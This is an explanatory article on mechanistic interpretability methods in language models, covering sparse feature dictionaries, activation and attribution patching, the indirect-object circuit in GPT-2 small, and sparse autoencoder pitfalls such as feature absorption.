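# Sparse Feature Dictionaries and Causal Circuit Analysis in Interpretability Research

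## What are a sparse feature dictionary and a causal circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers that govern a network's behaviour, so researchers have to recover the rules afterwards. Two methods have become common in work on language models. In dictionary learning, a researcher breaks the network's internal activity into a long list of recurring patterns, only a few of which are active on any one piece of text. This list is called a sparse feature dictionary, and each entry is a dictionary feature that ideally matches something a person can name, such as "plural subject". In circuit analysis, a researcher changes parts of the network while it runs and measures the effect on the output, in order to find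 a circuit, which is a small subset of the network's parts and connections that produces a given behaviour.

Subject-verb agreement in English will serve as the example. After "The parents", a language model should rate "are" above "is" as the next word, and after "The parent" it should do the opposite. The pair comes from a benchmark that *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) adapted from earlier data and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reused. Counting neighbouring words does not capture the rule, because after "The keys to the cabinet" the verb is plural even though the nearest noun is singular.

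### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In pythia-1b, a small open model, the vector has 2,048 entries. It then passes through 16 layers, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the architecture in a way that most later work has adopted. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. For one token position and one layer,

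new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

Any vector that a part of the model computes along the way is an activation.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, extracts information from the residual stream at each of those positions, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. In "The keys to the cabinet", some head has to move the information that "keys" is plural to "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. "The parents" is simpler because the subject is the last token. The MLP works on one position at a time. In pythia-1b, it multiplies the stream by a matrix to get 8,192 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and projects the result back down to 2,048 numbers.

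After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. Researchers who study a choice between two words usually track the logit difference:

logit("are") − logit("is") = log [ p("are") / p("is") ]

The value is positive when the model favours "are" and negative when it favours "is". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.48 in favour of the correct verb for pythia-1b on sentences like the one about the keys, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1.

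The difference isolates the model's choice between two words better than the probability of one word does. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) tested the model GPT-2 small on sentences in which the right next word was one of two names. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because many other words could also have come next.

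### Content and cause

Suppose a model has just processed "The parents" and its logit difference is clearly positive. A researcher with a feature dictionary asks what the directions active at this moment stand for. The dictionary approximates the activation as a weighted sum, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a number measuring how active that direction is. Most of the f's are zero. The few nonzero ones might have labels such as "plural noun", "family members" and "start of a sentence". All three labels could be correct, but only "plural noun" is obviously relevant to the verb, and the sum doesn't show whether later layers use even that one.

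A researcher looking for a circuit asks which parts of the model, if changed, would flip the answer to "is". One way to find out is to run the model on "The parent", copy the activation of a single part into the run on "The parents", and see whether the logit difference changes sign. If it does, that part matters to the choice. But the swap alone doesn't show whether the part carries grammatical number, the identity of the word "parents", or a preference for "are" computed by an earlier part. Explaining why the model produced "are" therefore also requires the dictionary, which is used to identify what the part carries.

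*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studies subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, a Google model, by swapping activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect on the verb of any attention head. The researchers would probably not have picked it by looking at where it attends, because its attention spreads broadly over the sentence. A head in layer 17 that focuses on the subject noun had a smaller effect.

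They then studied what head 7 contributes using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The analysis separated singular from plural subjects along a single direction, in English and in Spanish. One unit in the MLP of the same layer takes a positive value when the head's output points to the plural side, and then raises plural verb forms. When the output points to the singular side, the unit's value is negative and it raises singular forms. They also added the English direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The predicted verb changed to the plural, while the other top predictions stayed mostly the same. This test ties the direction's label to its effect, because a direction that merely correlated with the English word "parents" would not be expected to change a Spanish verb.

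Yao and colleagues found a similar circuit in pythia-1b, made up of one attention head and 18 units in the MLP layers. When they set this circuit to the values it takes when the subject has the opposite number (plural instead of singular, or the reverse), the average logit difference fell from +3.48 to −2.29, so the wrong verb had the higher logit on average. The ten units that act before the head respond strongly to plural subjects but respond to singular subjects only about as much as to words that aren't nouns, which suggests that singular is the model's default.

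Agreement is one of the easiest cases because the concept has two values, matched sentence pairs are simple to write, and everyone knew in advance what to look for. Marks and colleagues' main complaint about earlier fine-grained methods is that researchers must already know what they are looking for, so the methods do not help find mechanisms that nobody anticipated. Much of a dictionary's appeal to circuit researchers is that it does not require a guess beforehand.

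### Why researchers looked past neurons

The MLP neuron is the obvious unit for both kinds of work, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. In pythia-1b, a neuron is one of the 8,192 numbers in each MLP layer, taken after the nonlinearity. If every neuron tracked one concept, a researcher could read the content of an activation directly, and the neurons in a circuit would already be labeled. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons also make circuits harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another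 with five, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis, that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The strength of the concept is how far the activation extends along that direction, and when several concepts are present, their vectors add. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Although only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be at right angles to each other, the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

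Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can learn to exploit this. They trained a very small network to squeeze five input variables, standing in for concepts, into two numbers and then recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero. When the five variables were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each variable was usually zero, the network stored more of them, using directions that were not all at right angles.

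Rarity matters because active features can interfere with one another. If five directions are spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane and one is activated with strength 1, its two neighbours give false readings of 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, and the other two give −0.81. Adding a constant of −0.31 and then applying the ReLU removes all four errors and keeps most of the true signal. But if two directions 144 degrees apart are activated together, their own readings fall to zero and the direction between them gives a false positive reading. The scheme works only if such collisions are rare, so it suits concepts that are absent from most text.

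*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a theoretical counterpart, in which the number of concepts a layer can hold may be exponential in its number of neurons, even if a linear readout must recover each one. Whether large trained models use that capacity is an empirical question, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy result would generalise.

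*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week, and the weak version is hard to refute. Whether a concept appears linear also depends on how the researcher defines it. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers told white stones from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. The claim that Gemma 2B has a number direction meets that standard, but the general claim that "concepts are directions", which dictionary learning more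 or less takes for granted, does not.

The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible reason for it. If a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a model that has a single on-off neuron. Four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though the model has no overlapping directions. By itself, a polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a layer contains a dictionary of hidden directions.

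### Two meanings of "neuron"

Papers also use "neuron" to mean either the MLP neuron just described or a coordinate, which is any single dimension of any activation vector, such as the 517th of the 2,048 numbers in the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjusting every matrix that writes to it or reads from it, without changing the model's behavior. Each coordinate would then hold a mixture of the original ones, so the architecture gives no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean anything in particular. Inside an MLP, a rotation before the nonlinear function would change the result, because the function acts on each number separately. Researchers therefore say that the layer has a privileged basis. This makes it worth asking whether concepts line up with the layer's axes, though it doesn't guarantee that they do.

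The toy-model paper reserves "neuron" for axes of this kind. Marks and colleagues use the word for any axis-aligned direction, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it, and the "neuron circuits" they compare with dictionary features consist of coordinates. Yao and colleagues use it both for the MLP neurons they trace and for the model's hidden size, which they give as "2048 neurons". A reader who misses the distinction can mistake evidence against coordinates for evidence against MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues based their 2026 challenge to the standard case against neurons on this point.

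### A common origin

Dictionary learning and circuit analysis began as one programme. In March 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that neural networks consist of meaningful directions, which they called features, and that the weights between features form circuits. They identified circuits in InceptionV1 mostly by examining the weights. In one layer they found a car detector that looks for windows above and wheels below. In the next layer the car signal was spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs, which they called "superposition".

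"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) extended circuit analysis to transformers, but only to models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with MLP layers. "Toy Models of Superposition" (September 2022) offered a reason for this difficulty and named dictionary learning as a possible solution.

Two months later, Wang and colleagues published the first large circuit supported by interventions in a language model. It consists of 26 attention heads that together identify the indirect object of a sentence. Their technique extended causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues had brought to language models in 2020. They noted that their circuit was coarser than the 2020 definition of a circuit allowed, because its nodes were whole model components rather than directions. The two lines of research separated at this point,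 with circuit researchers holding strong causal evidence about units they had to interpret by hand and others looking for better units.

The results of that search appeared in the autumn of 2023, when Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues, a few weeks later, published work on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild an activation from a few dictionary features. Yun and colleagues had already applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model's residual stream in 2021. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their features by intervention, on the same indirect-object task that Wang's group had studied. In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) returned to the 2020 programme in nearly its original form, with learned features in place of neurons.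 It describes its approach as two steps, identifying features and then describing the circuits through which they interact.

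## How does activation patching find a circuit?

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found their agreement head in Gemma 2B by swapping activations between sentences, a method known as activation patching. To find a whole circuit, researchers repeat that experiment on every unit of the model, keep the units with large effects, and work out which of those feed into which others. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes this workflow, which earlier studies had mostly followed by hand.

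### A single patch

The researcher picks a behaviour and writes inputs that elicit it. Each of these clean inputs is paired with one that requires a different answer, such as "The parents" with "The parent". The two inputs should line up token by token, because each activation belongs to a position in the text. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes pairs of unequal length from its patching experiments for this reason.

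Next comes a measure of the output, m, here the logit difference between "are" and "is". The researcher runs the model on both inputs and saves the activations. Then the model runs on the clean input once more, but with one activation, a, overwritten by its value from the partner, a_patch. Everything downstream of a recomputes as usual. The indirect effect of that unit is

IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

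The "do" marks an intervention, in which the researcher sets the value directly. The term "indirect effect" comes from mediation analysis, where it means the part of a cause's influence that passes through an intermediate variable. If the logit difference is +3.0 in the clean run and +0.5 after the patch, the indirect effect is −2.5. Researchers average the effect over many pairs and often divide it by the gap between the two unpatched runs. If the unpatched run on "The parent" gives a logit difference of −3.0, the gap is 6.0 and this unit accounts for about 42% of it.

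GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a sweep over all heads and MLP blocks takes 156 patched runs per pair. The threshold for a large effect is a convention. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) flagged a head when its effect was two standard deviations from the average.

Copying an activation from the partner run, on "The parent", into the clean run is called noising, and it finds activations that the behaviour needs. In denoising, the researcher copies a clean activation into the partner run and looks for patches that restore "are". According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), denoising finds activations that are sufficient for the behaviour. The results can differ when two heads carry the same information and either one is enough. Noising one of them then changes almost nothing, while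 denoising either restores the answer.

The output measure also affects which units patching identifies. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right word, partly because probability can miss units that push against the right answer. The forum version of *How to use and interpret activation patching* adds that most patching effects are additive in logits, whereas probability exaggerates changes near a threshold.

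### What to put in the activation's place

Suppose an attention head writes a large constant vector that later layers rely on, plus a small component that depends on whether the subject is plural. Zero ablation sets the output to zero and removes both, so a large effect may only reflect the missing constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, which keeps the constant and removes whatever varies. Counterfactual ablation substitutes the head's output on the partner input, which keeps the constant but reverses the singular/plural signal instead of erasing it. This is why Yao and colleagues could push the average logit difference in pythia-1b well below zero.

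Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation on GPT-2 small and got noisy results. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses counterfactual values in its evaluations because a unit then takes only values that the model really produces. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) offers zero ablation for cases where no paired input exists, with a warning that zeroing takes activations outside their normal range. But when Conmy and colleagues tested their search method on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros and did poorly with counterfactual values.

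The partner input largely determines what the experiment tests. Patching between "The parents" and "The parent" tests for units that carry grammatical number. If the partner is "The teacher" instead, the experiment could also detect units that carry the noun's identity. If it is "The teachers", the correct verb stays the same, and patching the number units would have little effect even though the model depends on them. Mueller and colleagues make the same point about a task in which the model has to choose between two names. If the partner input replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

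Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of writing partner prompts. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar term, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", using factual questions to test GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of patching MLP layers peaked sharply around layer 16, and the peak was two to five times larger than with swapped words. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters, and they recommend swapping words instead.

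A search that needs no partner would avoid the problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond Patching*, 2026) propose one that collects gradients over paraphrases of the same prompt and looks for directions the paraphrases share. Its ten top-ranked heads for one well-studied task in GPT-2 small all belonged to the known circuit. But Zhang and colleagues still judge their rankings by patching in activations from corrupted inputs, so their evaluation depends on the choice of partner.

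### From units to connections

A circuit specifies which unit feeds which, so a list of important units is not enough to identify one. Each head or MLP block reads from the residual stream, which is the sum of the outputs of everything before it. Edge patching tests a single connection, or edge, by changing one term of the sum that one later unit receives and leaving that term intact for all the others. With heads and MLP blocks as its units, GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges.

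Wang and colleagues developed a related technique, path patching, to measure how one head affects a chosen receiver without going through other heads. They first record all activations on the original input and on a partner input. They then run the original input again with the sending head set to its value from the partner and every other head frozen at its original value, while the MLPs recompute. They take the receiver's activation from this run, insert it into a final run on the original input, and measure the change in the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised the method to arbitrary sets of paths, as the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts.

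### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching as their main tool in a 2022 study of GPT-2 small that most later work on circuits refers to. The task, which they call indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For the partner inputs, they used three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. They also used these three-name sentences to compute the averages for mean ablation, because averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which the model needs for the task.

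The researchers worked backward from the output. Using path patching from each head to the logits, they found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that raised "Mary" over "John". These heads attended mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To test whether the heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers fed name tokens through each head's output matrices and checked which words the result favoured. The input name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so they called these heads "name movers".

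The next question was why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Patching the paths into their queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, led to four heads in layers 7 and 8. These attend from the last word to the second "John", and without their signal the name movers shift attention toward the first "John". One more step back led to heads that detect the repetition. In all there are seven classes:

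| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at the word after the first "John" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using the record left by the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
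| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

Together they find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The negative name movers don't fit this procedure, and the researchers only speculate that these heads help the model hedge its predictions.

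Ablating all three name movers at once unexpectedly lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, took over their role. One possible cause of this backup behavior is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Backup heads seriously complicate the search for circuits, because a unit can be responsible for most of a behavior in the normal model and still show almost no effect when ablated.

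With everything outside the 26 heads ablated, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. In a harder test, the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, searching for sets whose removal would make the two behave differently. The worst sets produced a gap of 3.09, against an original logit difference of 3.56, so the account is incomplete. But a prediction based on it was correct. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time when an added sentence mentioned Mary again, compared with 0.4% when the sentence mentioned John instead.

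IOI has since become a standard test case. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 examples for their 2025 benchmark, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) revisits the task using dictionary features. The circuit is now so well known that AI systems can recite it, so an AI agent that appears to discover it may be remembering it. In an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads and gives what it calls the canonical indices, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley.

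### Automating the search

Zhang and Nanda later tested how much of the IOI circuit they could find by activation patching one head at a time. Using probability or logit difference as the measure, they found at most one of the three name movers. Finding the rest had taken path patching and a lot of manual inspection, which would be impractical to repeat for every behaviour.

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the patching. It starts at the output and works backward through the model. At each unit, it replaces the value on each incoming edge, one edge at a time, with the value from the partner input. It then measures how much further the model's next-word probabilities move from those of the intact model. If the increase is below a threshold, the edge stays replaced. Otherwise, ACDC restores it. The remaining edges form the circuit. Each test therefore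 runs on a model that earlier replacements have altered, and in one of their experiments the order of the tests changed the result.

On a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very low. Its performance also varied a lot with the partner inputs and the output measure, so researchers still have to make the choices described above carefully.

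### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC needs a separate test for every edge, and the number of tests grows quickly as the units get finer. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion MLP neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one separately is infeasible. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda) proposes estimating the effects from gradients instead.

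Treat m as a function of the one activation a, with the rest of the clean run given. Its Taylor expansion around the clean value is

m(a_patch) = m(a_clean) + (a_patch − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a + higher-order terms

where the gradient ∂m/∂a is taken at a_clean. Dropping the higher-order terms and subtracting m(a_clean) from both sides leaves the estimate

IE ≈ (a_patch − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all units on a given pair of inputs.

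If an activation has a gradient of 0.8 and the patch would lower it by 1.5, the estimated effect on m is 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.2. This would be exact if m were linear in the activation, but the gradient only gives the slope at the clean value. If the slope falls steadily from 0.8 to zero as the activation moves toward its patched value, the average slope is 0.4 and the true effect is −0.6, half the estimate.

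Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found errors of about this size in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates for edges were on average about twice the true effects and correlated fairly weakly with them (R² of 0.27). Even so, ranking edges by these estimates recovered published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

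Underestimates are the bigger danger, since a researcher who sees a score near zero will probably not look at the unit again. Kramár and colleagues identify two causes, saturation and cancellation. Saturation occurs when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token. The attention weights then barely respond to small changes, so the gradient is close to zero even if a full patch would move the attention elsewhere. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. Cancellation occurs when a unit's effects have opposite signs. Suppose a unit changes the output by −1.0 directly and by +0.8 through later layers, for a true total of −0.2. If the gradient overstates the second part by a quarter, the estimate is zero. They address this by repeating the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time,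 so that the two parts don't cancel in every estimate. They also advise actually patching the top-ranked units afterwards, which removes false positives and takes little extra compute.

Integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on explaining predictions, handles curvature by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the example, five evenly spaced points starting from the clean value have slopes of 0.8, 0.64, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.16. Their average, 0.48, gives an estimate of −0.72, much closer to the true −0.6. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applies the idea to edges, also with five steps. It blends the two input texts at the token embeddings, so all activations change together and the result remains an approximation even with many steps.

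On each of six tasks in GPT-2 small, their scores had a correlation above 0.8 with true patching, higher than single-gradient scores had. For subject-verb agreement, tested with pairs like "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", the single gradient scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block too low. The resulting circuits failed completely until they included 1,000 edges. On IOI, however, true patching still found clearly better circuits than either gradient method when the measure was logit difference. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses the method to find the circuit behind inflated statements of confidence.

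*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass. Its method, relevance patching, uses the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. In practice, the backward pass treats certain quantities as constants, such as the scaling factor in the normalisation layers. GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2's MLPs, shows why this can help. At an input of −1, its output is about −0.16 and its slope about −0.08, so the gradient predicts that raising the input to 0 will lower the output, but the output rises to 0. RelP instead uses the ratio of output to input, 0.16, which predicts this change exactly.

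They tested the method on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models and computed the correlation of each set of estimates with the results of true patching. Each cell below gives the correlation for attribution patching first and then for RelP, both rounded to two decimals.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
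| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP's gain over attribution patching is largest for MLP outputs. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, attribution patching was slightly better. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching, but it requires choosing suitable rules for each model architecture. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, even RelP's estimates correlate only moderately with the true effects. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so estimates that were all double the true effects would still have a correlation of 1.

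### What a circuit of heads leaves open

The nodes of a circuit found this way are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and sometimes single coordinates. A head in GPT-2 small writes a vector with 64 degrees of freedom at each token. Patching the head replaces the whole vector, so a large effect doesn't show which part of the vector matters.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where "John" first appeared. They built six sets of sentences that kept, scrambled or reversed each kind of information, and patched in the heads' outputs from each set. Scrambling the name but keeping the position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the name but reversing the position lowered it to −0.99. The heads therefore carry both signals, and position matters more. How they encode position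 remained unclear, but adding text before the sentence made no difference, which suggests that they use the distance between the two mentions of the name.

This analysis required sentences built specifically to study one class of heads, and it could only test for signals that somebody had already thought of. The study did not analyze the MLP blocks this way or establish what they contribute. Ablating any one of them after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them together left the model unable to do the task. Individual coordinates are smaller units than heads or MLP blocks, but what they represent also has to be worked out.

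## How does dictionary learning find features?

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher picks one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 12, runs the model on a large amount of text, and saves the activations. The SAE then learns a dictionary from these activations, without the researcher specifying which concepts to look for.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder is the weighted sum of directions from the first section, in matrix form:

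f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has m rows, one per feature, and b_enc holds m constants, so f is a list of m non-negative feature activations. The columns of W_dec are the directions d₁ to d_m, b_dec is the constant vector, and x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions. For example, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trained 65,536 features on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. Many papers call a dictionary feature a "latent" to distinguish it from any concepts the model itself uses.

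Training adjusts both matrices and both constant vectors to minimise the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with feature activity, and the number λ sets its weight. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), raising λ from 2 to 10 on a four-layer transformer cut the average number of active features per token from 82 to 9, while the normalised error rose from 0.10 to 0.25. The directions usually have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every f and doubling every d.

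The L1 penalty makes the SAE systematically underestimate how active features are. If an activation is exactly a times one feature's direction, and the SAE gives that feature an activation of f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Two designs from 2024 avoid this by separating the decision about which features are active from the estimate of how active they are. TopK, from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, keeps the k largest feature activations on each token, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, learns a threshold for each feature. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.3 becomes 0 and a value of 0.7 stays 0.7. JumpReLU's penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their activations. Because a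 count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one.

### What the loss leaves out

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). There are two obvious ways to rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly:

2 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 2

1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 2.8

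The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the penalty is lower for the single direction. Mixtures that use the third direction with strength t have a penalty of 2.8 − 0.4t, which is lowest at t = 2, when the third direction is used alone. Counting active features also favours the single direction, which needs one feature instead of two.

Now suppose the first coordinate stands for colour and the second for shape, and later layers read them separately. The loss stays the same because it contains only x, x̂ and f. It depends on which activations occur and how often, not on how the model uses them. The Apollo Research essay *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* therefore distinguishes "features of the activations" from "features of the model". In its example, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. An SAE with four features will learn one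 for each object, with one active at a time, although the model computes with colour and shape. Tuning the penalty probably wouldn't help, because the four combined features are the sparser description at any setting.

Anthropic had listed this as an open problem in 2024 and suggested a second penalty, on each feature's activation times the gradient of the model's own loss. In a quick trial on a one-layer transformer, the resulting features looked about as good as ordinary ones. The new penalty would not fix the two-dimensional example either. If a and b are the contributions of the two coordinates, the penalty is |a + b| for the single direction and |a| + |b| for the pair. The first is never larger than the second, so the penalty never favours the pair. A combined feature is still a usable description. If the layers that read colour treat "blue square" and "blue circle" alike, a researcher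 can discover this by tracing the connections.

### Attaching labels

Training produces numbered features without names. The most common way to name a feature is to run the model on a large corpus and collect the passages on which the feature is most active. These passages contain a lot of irrelevant text, so some researchers delete words as long as the feature keeps at least half its activation. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) contrast these methods with output-side readouts, which multiply the feature's direction by the output vector of every word in the vocabulary to find the words it directly promotes. For one feature in their survey, a top passage describes how cooking changes starch, and the promoted words include "food", "Foods" and "products". The readout is biased toward frequent words because their output vectors tend to be long.

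Nobody can read passages for a million features, so language models now write most descriptions. Researchers give a model passages that activate a feature, and the model generates a label. They then test the label with a second prompt, in which a model uses it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature and got an average score of 0.72.

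A feature's top passages are those where it is most active, so they can't show cases where the text fits the feature's label but the feature is inactive.

### Splitting and absorption

Such cases are common. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B with a feature that looks like "starts with S". It is active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for the various spellings of "short" is active instead. The "short" feature's direction contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it contributes roughly as much of that component. Ablating the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component, the ablation had no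 significant effect, so the specific feature had absorbed the general one.

The sparsity penalty favors combining features that occur together. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles, both present with strength 1. Representing them with two separate features gives a penalty of 2, while using one feature that points halfway between them gives a penalty of √2, about 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the combined feature can represent both whenever "short" appears. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this effect with four artificial features at right angles. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the SAE feature for the general one switched off whenever the specific one was present.

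Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, and more often in wide and very sparse ones. It differs from feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary, such as separate features for uppercase and lowercase L. Splitting is fairly harmless because each narrow feature still has an accurate label, whereas absorption leaves a feature whose label is plausible but has arbitrary exceptions. A circuit for spelling would need the "starts with S" feature plus another feature for each exceptional word.

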